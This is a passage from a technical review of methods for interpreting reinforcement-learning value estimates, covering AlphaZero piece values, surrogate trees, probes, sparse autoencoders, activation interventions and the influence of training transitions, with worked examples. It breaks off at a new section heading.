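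Interpreting the individual weights requires more caution. Stockfish's mobility score counts the squares that pieces attack, and its king-safety score counts attackers near the king, so the two overlap and can share credit, as KnightCap's rook features can. Even when a concept's weight is near zero, the network might use the concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

### Piece values from game results

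Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) fitted another set of AlphaZero piece values to game results rather than to the network's own estimates. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, they took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. They fitted a tanh of the piece differences to the final result z of each game, which was −1, 0 or 1. With the pawn set to 1, they got 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

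They did the same for nine variants of chess, after training a new AlphaZero on each. The values changed most when pawns became more mobile.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pawns can always move two squares forward | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The other pieces lose value here partly because their values are measured in pawns, and the pawn has become stronger. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less diverse than human games.

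A short calculation shows what a fit to results describes. Let V be the true expected result from a position when AlphaZero plays both sides, and let g be the fitted function. Then

average of (z − g)² = average of (z − V)² + average of (V − g)²

The cross term vanishes because the luck in the result, z − V, averages to zero in every position. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, so the g that best fits the results also best fits the true values. Tomašev and colleagues therefore approximated the true value function of AlphaZero's play, whereas McGrath and colleagues approximated the network's estimate of it.

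If both fits used the same positions and squared error, they would give the same weights when the network's estimates were perfect. A difference in the weights would then mean that the network's errors are related to material. The two published fits can't be compared this way because one used human games and absolute error, while the other used AlphaZero's games and squared error.

Early in training, piece values fitted to the network's estimates could differ widely from those fitted to game results. The untrained network's estimates had no detectable relationship with material. But an extra queen probably helps even in games between very weak players, so a fit to the results of those games could still give the queen a high value.

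AlphaZero's value head learns from final results as well. Its training minimizes (z − v)², according to *Chess AI*, a review of chess programs. This is Monte Carlo learning, without bootstrapping, so AlphaZero's piece values are not evidence about how TD learning shapes a value network. A small qualification is that the network's own estimate decided the result of some games it trained on, because McGrath and colleagues allowed AlphaZero to resign in 80% of training games if that estimate put its expected score at 5% or less.

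### Trees with a formula at each leaf

A single weighted sum approximates most networks only crudely. A decision tree can approximate them more closely by dividing the states into groups with yes-or-no questions and using a separate linear function, called a leaf, for each group. For the key-and-door networks, one question is enough. If the agent is at the door, the estimate is 10x₁, and otherwise it is 0.

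Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted linear model U-trees to the value estimates of DQN agents. Their method, LMUT, builds one tree per action. It adjusts a leaf's weights as new states arrive and splits the leaf if the fit stops improving enough. It chooses the split that makes the network's estimates most similar within each part.

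They tested LMUT on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and steering a bird between pipes from screen images. They compared it with CART, whose leaves are constants, and M5, whose leaves are linear functions. All three learned from states recorded during the network's training. A fourth tree, CUT, learned its values by reinforcement learning, with no network to imitate. The table shows the average score when each function chose the actions.

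| Function | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −126.4 | 175.5 | 123.4 |
| LMUT | −154.6 | 145.8 | 97.6 |
| M5 with linear leaves | −178.7 | 50.0 | 78.3 |
| CART | −157.2 | 100.5 | 79.1 |
| CUT, learned directly | −200.0 | 20.9 | 78.5 |

The surrogate that matched the network's values most closely sometimes played worse than a less accurate one. In Mountain Car, M5's root mean square error was 0.24, compared with 0.94 for LMUT, but M5 scored 24 points lower. The same reversal occurred in Flappy Bird, while LMUT was best on both measures in Cart Pole. Liu and colleagues explain that the records included many poor moves from early in training. M5 fitted all the records equally, whereas LMUT fitted the more recent ones, made by a skilled agent, more closely. An average error over all states can hide mistakes in the few states where a wrong choice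 greatly lowers the score.

LMUT did slightly better in all three tasks when it learned from states visited by the fully trained network. This version also had fewer leaves, but still 453 for Mountain Car and 416 for Cart Pole. Anyone can check a single estimate by following the questions to a leaf and adding up a few terms, but the whole function is harder to read. Mountain Car has only two inputs, position and speed, so a plain map of the network's estimates would be easier to understand than 453 formulas. Saulières similarly writes that trees representing policies are readable only "to the extent of the size of the tree".

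Liu and colleagues summarized the large trees by scoring each feature's influence. The score is the amount by which splits on the feature reduce variation in the estimates, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on the feature's weight. In Mountain Car, velocity scored 377 and position 171, which they said agreed with the common understanding of the task. But the factor depends on the features' units. Velocity has much smaller values than position in this task, so it tends to need larger weights, which could account for much of its lead.

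### Curves and symbolic formulas

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. The estimate is a constant plus one function of each feature:

v(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

This solves the problem in Song and colleagues' example, where the value is 10|x| and the best linear fit gives x a weight of 0, because a V-shaped curve matches the value exactly. It doesn't help with the key and the door, because a curve for a feature that is always 0 or 1 is equivalent to a weight. That task needs a function of both features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes models that add such functions for pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. There are 45 possible pairs for 10 features and 190 for 20, so someone has to select the pairs that matter. A function of three features can't be shown on a single heat map.

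An additive model can also learn values without a network to imitate. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of one policy from data that another policy may have collected. They make each curve a weighted sum of smooth bumps and choose the weights so that the TD errors average about zero. A penalty on each curve as a whole removes unneeded features. With five remaining features and two actions, a reader has at most ten curves to look at.

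Each curve must average zero over a reference set of states, which removes the ambiguity that affected the weights for Taxi. Zhao, Shi and colleagues point out that a feature without a curve may still affect rewards or transitions. They can leave a feature out if it adds no information about the return once the other features are known. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a switch that adds 0.9 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next has no effect on the return.

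They prove that the error in the estimated value depends on the number of relevant features and only on the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from 100 candidate features to 10,000 doubles that logarithm. The guarantee assumes the true values are additive and depend on few features, so it wouldn't cover the key-and-door task.

Symbolic regression searches for a function without fixing its form in advance. It tries formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and favors those that are both accurate and simple (*Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, 2025). For the key and the door, it could find 10x₁x₂, which is shorter than either network and exact in all four states.

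However, other short formulas may fit equally well. The formula 10 × min(x₁, x₂) also matches all four states, but when both inputs are 0.5 it gives 5, while the product gives 2.5. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produces a range of plausible formulas, because a single best formula hides the uncertainty about which one is right. Its tests used a benchmark of physics equations, and the robot study modelled motion, so neither shows how well short formulas can imitate a value network. A formula can also grow until it is as hard to follow as a large tree.

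### Imitating a network or learning directly

A readable function can have different weights depending on whether we fit it to a network's outputs or train it directly by TD. In the A-B-C example, a linear surrogate for a network that has learned the true values gives f a weight of +4, as Monte Carlo learning did, whereas training a linear function directly with TD(0) gives f a weight of −1.

Imitation doesn't always avoid this problem, because the network may have learned by TD too. A linear surrogate that perfectly matched a network with the TD(0) estimates would also give f a weight of −1.

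The tree experiments give some evidence that imitating a network is easier than learning a tree directly from experience. CUT, which learns from experience, scored low, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this approach is difficult. LMUT easily beat CUT, but its linear leaves may explain part of the difference. CART is a fairer comparison because its leaves are constants, like CUT's. CART scored much higher than CUT in Mountain Car and Cart Pole and about the same in Flappy Bird. But it needed more than 55,000 leaves for Cart Pole, which is too many to read.

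Newer methods train trees directly by gradient descent, but these trees mostly represent policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this approach to avoid the information lost when a trained policy is converted into a tree. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) adds that a tree that performs better isn't necessarily easy to interpret, and tries to make decisions easier to follow by having the agent choose several actions at a time.

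A simpler function can also be fitted to the policy. *ReShap* (2026) uses trained agents to derive linear formulas for choosing actions, including one with eight inputs for the game Lunar Lander. But even a perfect copy of a policy would not reveal the value estimates behind it. If a DQN agent's estimates for every action rose by 100, the agent would make the same choices, so a surrogate for those choices would not change.

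## Looking for concepts inside a value network

The two key-and-door networks have the same surrogate because a surrogate copies only a network's outputs. To tell such networks apart, an analyst has to look at their *activations*, the numbers that the hidden units produce for a given input. A *linear probe* tests whether a weighted sum of the activations matches a concept the analyst has chosen. With a *sparse autoencoder*, the analyst can look for concepts without listing them first. An *intervention* changes an activation while the network is running to test whether the estimate depends on it.

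### Reading a concept from the activations

To build a probe, the analyst runs the network on many states, records one layer's activations, and labels each state with the concept's value, such as 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The probe is a linear regression from the activations to the labels, and fitting it doesn't change the network. The table gives the R² of such probes for the key-and-door networks, with the four states equally common.

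| Concept | Raw inputs | One-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Is at the door | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Has the key and is at the door | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have a perfect score for the combination because their last layer computes a correct estimate as a weighted sum of the activations. The raw inputs score only 0.67, so the hidden units have made the combination easier to read. But the one-unit network has lost some information about the key, because its hidden unit outputs 0 in three of the four states, and the agent has the key in one of those three.

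McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network. It has 20 layers before it divides into the value head and the part that suggests moves, and each layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8's evaluation, and another 116 were their own, for concepts such as forks and pins. They fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and saved version of the network. Numerical concepts had 100,000 training positions from human games and 30,000 test positions. Some yes-or-no concepts had only about half as many training positions because those concepts are rare.

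Each probe for a numerical concept minimizes

average of (concept − probe output)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

apart from a similar small penalty on the constant. The penalty pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns. It also keeps the probe simple. The board position determines every one of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could compute them all from the raw input, or even from a scrambled copy of it. A good score from a simple probe is evidence that the network has done some of that work.

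One control fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board input, to measure what the network's layers added. The other trained the probe to predict random numbers, because if the method did well at that, its results on chess could not be trusted.

### When and where concepts appear in AlphaZero

Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for a position from the network's activations. Their predictions became much better after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probes had an R² above 0.75 after ten layers. Predictions of many other concepts started to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

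Some concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, became steadily easier to read in later layers of the network. McGrath and colleagues took the checkmate result as a sign that the network computes at least one move ahead, before AlphaZero's search begins.

In well-trained networks, other concepts (threats, the difference in material, and imbalance) were most readable in an early layer and much less readable in later ones, so an analyst who examined only the last layer would have missed them. The later layers may use these concepts and then discard them, or store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

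Low scores are hard to interpret. Each side's piece count is an exact weighted sum of the raw input, and so is the difference between the two counts. The probes could easily find either count in the input, but the difference became readable only after training. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which limits how many activations a probe can use. They suspect the penalty also explains why concepts involving pawns tended to score badly, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

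McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search follows exchanges further. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

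### Concepts that are present but unused

A probe can find a concept that does not affect the value estimate. Suppose we give the one-unit key-and-door network a second hidden unit that copies the door input and has an outgoing weight of 0. A probe can now read the door perfectly, but the new unit doesn't change any estimate. Something similar could easily happen in AlphaZero. The layers that McGrath and colleagues probed feed both the value head and the move suggestions, so a concept might be there only to help choose moves.

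The probe may also have found a different concept that correlates with the chosen one. On the delivery robot's fixed route, the number of steps taken is always 3 minus the number of battery bars, so a probe for steps taken will have an R² of 1 even if the network's only input is the battery level. Testing the probe on more shifts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same relationship holds in all of them. Telling the two concepts apart would require a change that breaks the relationship, such as a recharge halfway through a shift. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and can't establish whether the network uses a concept.

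### Finding concepts without a list

A probe can find only what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations h from one layer, turns it into a *code* f, and rebuilds the activations from the code:

f = max(0, Eh + a)

ĥ = Df + b

Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, a and b to minimize

squared distance between h and ĥ + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The code usually has many more entries than the layer has activations, but the penalty keeps most entries at zero for any one input. Each entry is a learned feature, as distinct from the input features in our other examples. Each column of D is the activation pattern that one learned feature represents.

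Suppose a robot's network has two hidden units and produces activations of (1, 0) for a parcel, (0, 1) for a charger and (0.6, 0.8) for rain. An autoencoder with only the parcel and charger patterns could represent rain as 0.6 of a parcel and 0.8 of a charger, for a total of 1.4. With a third pattern for rain, the total is 1, so the penalty on the total favours a separate feature. Someone labels this feature "rain" after seeing that it is raining in all the inputs that activate it most strongly. However, a weak parcel signal and a stronger charger signal could together produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would then activate the rain feature.

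The reconstruction also leaves things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced one layer of a language model's activations with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An autoencoder is a kind of surrogate for a layer, so its fidelity needs checking like any other surrogate's.

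Several recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to agents, mostly to networks that choose actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the training objective so that the code also predicts a game-playing agent's preferences among actions. This encourages the learned features to keep information that matters for behaviour. The same idea would work with a value estimate as the target. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. It chooses which layer to analyse by measuring how often the robot succeeds with the autoencoder connected, which is a more practical test of fidelity than squared error.

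Two studies come closer to value estimates because they look for signs that a robot will succeed or fail. With a reward of 1 for completing the task and no discounting, the chance of success is the value. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 attempts at robot tasks and keeps only the 64 strongest features at each step. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that holding a feature at a large value while the robot's network runs can test whether the network uses that feature. *SAEPO* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features in training, to work out how much credit each word fragment in a language model's output should get.

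### Changing an activation

To intervene on a network, the analyst runs it twice on the same state, first without changes. In the second run, the analyst changes one or more activations and computes the later layers from the changed values. The difference between the two value estimates is the effect of the change.

In the two-unit key-and-door network, the hidden units output 1 and 0.5 when the agent has the key but is away from the door. The estimate is 10 × 1 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. If we set the second unit to 0, the estimate rises to 10, so this unit cancels the key's contribution. Setting the first unit to 0 gives −10, which is harder to interpret. No state in the task produces activations of 0 and 0.5, so training never fitted the estimate for that combination.

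McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for AlphaZero, where artificial activations might make the later layers behave incoherently. Changing the chess position instead is also difficult, because changing one concept can change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

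### Coins and buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a value estimate back to hidden features, then tested their interpretation by editing the network. Their agent played CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. One network produced both the estimate and the policy.

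"Understanding RL Vision" applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the screen. The path ran from zero activations to the actual ones, and each activation received a share of the estimate. The paper then grouped the shares into a few patterns and named each pattern after the parts of the screen that activated it most. Some patterns responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the estimate and the hazards usually lowered it.

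This helped explain some errors in the estimate. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching in front of a mottled background. A plot of the estimate would show both changes but not their causes.

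For the test, Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that one of the patterns had no effect on that layer. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and counted how many it failed because of each kind of object.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
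| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased deaths from the intended hazard. In the last row, deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, possibly because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because a wrong label would probably have led to a different kind of failure.

The edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the feature increased these losses by only about 39% as much as invisibility did, and repeated edits could not raise that figure above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the analysis had missed. The test measured deaths, which depend directly on the policy, so it confirms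 what the feature detects, but the evidence for the feature's effect on the value estimate still comes from the attribution.

Some shares had an unexpected sign. Hilton and colleagues suggest a cause that would also apply to linear weights. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The wall's negative share wouldn't mean that walls are bad, just as the negative weight on one parcel counter didn't mean that parcels were bad.

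Hilton and colleagues could easily find readable features in only one of the network's five image-processing layers, and their success depended on how many levels the agent had trained on. With 100,000 training levels, two researchers judged 84% of the features interpretable on average. With 100 levels, the average was 20%, and the agent finished only about 63% of new levels. One such agent seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its value estimate relied on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues propose that varied training leads to readable features, but call the idea highly unproven. The ratings were also rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%.

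### Signals like TD errors in a language model

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text and need not have a value head. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of TD learning in one anyway. They had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of two states without a reward, and the second earned a reward. To make the first choice well, a player has to consider what the next state is worth. The model's weights stayed fixed, so any learning had to come from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

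Llama often found the best choices. A Q-learning program predicted Llama's choices better than a program that considered only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 blocks of layers and compared the learned features with the TD errors of the Q-learning program. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so the feature and the TD error share about a third of their variation. The feature also jumped when the rewards or the effects of the choices suddenly changed, as a TD error would.

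Setting this one feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. As a control, setting the feature least correlated with the TD error to zero didn't make the play less like Q-learning. Holding the TD feature at −10 instead made features in later blocks less correlated with both Q-values and TD errors.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid. Zeroing four features that had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error clearly reduced its accuracy, while zeroing four unrelated features hardly changed it. In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next name. Its learned features correlated more strongly with a successor representation (maximum 0.62) than with a simple record of which point follows which (maximum 0.49). Removing the feature most like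 a TD error cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

The interventions are the most convincing part of the study. With so many features in 80 blocks, some would correlate with almost any signal by chance, but removing a chance match shouldn't damage play predictably. The control was a feature with a very low correlation, which may be off most of the time, and setting it to zero would then change nothing. An unrelated feature that is just as active would be a better control. The TD errors also came from a separate program, because Llama had no value output. The results are therefore good evidence that Llama uses a signal resembling a TD error, but weaker evidence that it updates a value estimate by the TD rule. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model computes the signal, and that their autoencoders work only for the tasks they were trained on.

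*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar signals in individual neurons as language models reason through problems. Probes identify "value neurons", which predict the expected value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", which predict the TD error at each reasoning step. Dopamine neurons are named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Interventions support the link between the value neurons and reward. The study also uses the neurons to predict the model's confidence and to guide a search through possible reasoning steps. Both uses would work even if the neurons only reflected a value signal computed elsewhere.

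The effect of an intervention at one strength, such as −10, may not reveal what a feature means at the strengths that normally occur. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single pattern that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. Hewitt also found patterns that each steered the model towards one task when added alone, but towards an unrelated task when added in pairs.

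### Whether single neurons have single meanings

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers believed that individual neurons (hidden units) mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping patterns, as the robot's two units did with parcels, chargers and rain. If so, researchers could not identify the concepts by reading neurons one at a time.

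Nick Cammarata, who devised the weight edits in the CoinRun study, now disputes this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the best-known examples were misread and that much of the apparent mixing is ordinary generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think them unrelated. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

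In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron may still respond to unrelated inputs at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

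Neurons can also be useful when we can't fully explain them. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they needed no labelled examples.

The more optimistic reading has drawn objections. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study with Cammarata's help, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

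The number of neurons is a problem even if each one is clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for each piece of text. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested this on 23 language models by measuring how many neurons had to stay active for each piece of text to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

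The evidence in this dispute comes from language models and, in Cammarata's essay, image classifiers. None of it tests whether TD training gives a value network's neurons single meanings. The CoinRun network offers a little direct evidence, which is mixed. The patterns Hilton and colleagues found were close to single channels, the image-processing equivalent of neurons, so removing the buzzsaw pattern was almost the same as switching off one channel. But the coin pattern also responded strongly to something unrelated to coins, a white square in the top left corner of the screen which indicated that the agent was moving right at full speed. Only the location on the screen separated the two responses.

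Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, the meaning of an estimate could still be unclear. Every hidden unit in the key-and-door networks has one simple function, yet the two networks lead to different explanations of the same estimates.

Some of the largest research teams have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. That team now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without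 writing out their reasoning. A full explanation can be hard to reach even for a small network. The CoinRun network had just 144 channels in its image-processing layers, but the researchers studying it could not find all the ways it detected a buzzsaw.

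## Tracing an estimate to the experience it was learned from

Even a complete account of a value network's hidden units would not show which experience produced a particular estimate, because it would describe only the finished function. One way to find out is to delete a recorded transition (a state, the reward that followed and the next state), learn again from the rest, and see how much the estimate changes. That change is the transition's *influence* on the estimate. For a linear value function, we can calculate it exactly without training again.

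### Removing one transition from a linear value function

*Least-squares TD* finds the TD fixed point by solving Mw = c directly instead of making many small updates. M and c can be sums over the recorded transitions instead of averages, since the solution is the same. A transition with feature lists x before and x′ after adds x(x − γx′)ᵀ to M and Rx to c, so we can remove the transition by subtracting those terms.

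In the A-B-C example, the features are the constant and f, and each transition occurs once.

| Transition | Contribution to M | Contribution to c |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, reward −1 | [[0, 1], [0, 1]] | (−1, −1) |
| B to the end, reward 10 | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | (10, 0) |
| C to the end, reward 0 | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | (0, 0) |
| Sum | [[2, 1], [0, 1]] | (9, −1) |

If w₁ is the constant's weight and w₂ is the weight of f, the equations are 2w₁ + w₂ = 9 and w₂ = −1. They give the familiar weights of 5 and −1 and an estimate of 4 for A. Without C's transition, the first equation becomes w₁ + w₂ = 9, so the constant's weight rises to 10 and the estimate for A rises to 9, its true value.

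The agent can never reach C from A, so what happens in C should not affect the estimate for A. It does here only because B and C are aliased. The reward of 0 in C lowers the estimate for B, which in turn lowers the estimate for A through bootstrapping. Neither the weights nor an attribution to A's features would show this.

If we add a feature that is 1 only in B, or use Monte Carlo learning, removing C leaves the estimate for A at 9. But a transition with a large influence isn't necessarily bad data. Removing C corrects the estimate for A but raises the estimate for C from 5 to 10, further from its true value of 0.

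A general formula avoids solving the equations again for each transition. Let d = x − γx′, and let u be the change in the weights when we remove the transition. The new weights must satisfy

(M − xdᵀ)(w + u) = c − Rx

Since Mw = c and the TD error δ is R − dᵀw, this simplifies to Mu = (dᵀu − δ)x. So u is a multiple of M⁻¹x, and solving for the multiple gives

u = −δ / (1 − h) × M⁻¹x, where h = dᵀM⁻¹x

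For C, δ is −5, M⁻¹x is (0.5, 0) and h is 0.5, so removing its transition raises the constant's weight by 5. A transition whose TD error is zero at the fixed point has no influence unless h is 1, in which case the remaining data no longer determine all the weights. For A's transition, h is 1 because no other transition has any information about f.

The influence of a group of transitions can differ from the sum of their separate influences. With 100 copies of each transition, removing one copy of C raises the estimate for A by about 0.025. The separate influences of the 100 copies of C total about 2.5, but removing them together raises the estimate by 5. An analyst who looks only at single transitions could miss a problem that many similar ones share.

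The delivery robot example shows that the most influential transition isn't always the one with the reward. The table gives the results of removing each step from the record of one shift.

| Removed step | Reward | Battery weight | Parcel weight | Estimate after the first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.37 | 10.96 | 8.22 |
| First delivery | 10 | −1.00 | 11.00 | 9.00 |
| Drive to the second address | 0 | −10.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |
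| Second delivery | 10 | −0.92 | 10.09 | 8.26 |

After the first delivery, the only remaining reward comes from the second. Yet removing the second delivery from the data hardly changes the estimate, because the robot can learn from the first delivery that parcels are valuable. If the robot stored its estimates in a table that started at zero, removing the second delivery would reduce the estimate from 9 to 0. Influence therefore measures how much an estimate depends on a past experience, while other methods recover the future rewards behind the estimate.

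An earlier paper, *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (2016), uses the removal calculation to check accuracy. It removes one whole trajectory at a time and compares the resulting estimates with the returns in that trajectory. This gives an error for each value of λ, which the designer can use to choose a value.

### Showing influential transitions to a doctor

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, used influence to check value estimates in medicine. Hospitals can't safely try a treatment policy just to measure its value, so researchers estimate the value from records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. A few unusual or incorrect records could determine the result. Gottesman and colleagues measured each transition's influence on the policy's estimated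 value and flagged any transition whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%.

They derived exact formulas for linear functions and for a kernel method, and used the kernel method in their experiments. In its simplest form, the kernel method estimates the value of a state and action by averaging over similar recorded transitions (neighbours). Each neighbour contributes a target y, which is its reward plus the discounted estimate for what came next. Removing one of n neighbours changes the average by (average − y) / (n − 1). This also changes the estimates for earlier states that depend on that average. With a linear function, removing a transition changes the weights, which can change the estimates for all states at once.

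A transition tends to have more influence when it has few neighbours and leads to unusual returns. Sometimes an influential transition leads to a state where the policy would take an action unlike any recorded in similar states. Even without an expert's opinion, Gottesman and colleagues treat this as a sign that the data can't support an evaluation.

They first tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth. The policy was to give chemotherapy for 15 months and then stop until month 30. The simulated doctors mostly followed it but sometimes chose at random.

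| Simulated data | Error in the estimated value | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of records | Under 1% | Nothing |
| Too few records | 38% | A sequence leading to a dead end |
| Somewhat unpredictable patients | 8% | Typical responses to treatment |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | Patients who responded unusually |

In the last two cases, the flags alone don't show whether the estimate is reliable. Someone has to judge whether the patients are typical.

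The second test used intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, from the public database MIMIC-III. The policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases in one set of 346 hospital stays. Another 346 stays, with 6,863 transitions, supplied the data for evaluating it. Twenty-nine variables described the patient, and the 16 possible treatments combined four levels of fluids with four levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on the next blood-pressure reading.

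The method flagged six transitions, few enough for an intensive-care doctor to examine. One of them had an influence of 29% on the estimate. It showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated, although the patient was alert and the readings before and after were stable. The doctor concluded that the drop was either a measurement error or too brief to matter. Gottesman and colleagues replaced the reading with the patient's last normal one and repeated the analysis, which no longer flagged the transition.

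In another case, a patient suddenly got worse, but the record showed no treatment until the following step. The doctor attributed this to an incorrect time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed this flag too. An expert could find errors like these among thousands of records only with help. Nobody knew the policy's true value, though, so these cases don't show that the corrected estimate was more accurate.

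Influence also depends on the estimation method. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same simulated cancer data, each had a different set of five most influential patient histories. An error in a transition that has little influence on one estimate may therefore still matter to another.

### Replaying a log and learning again

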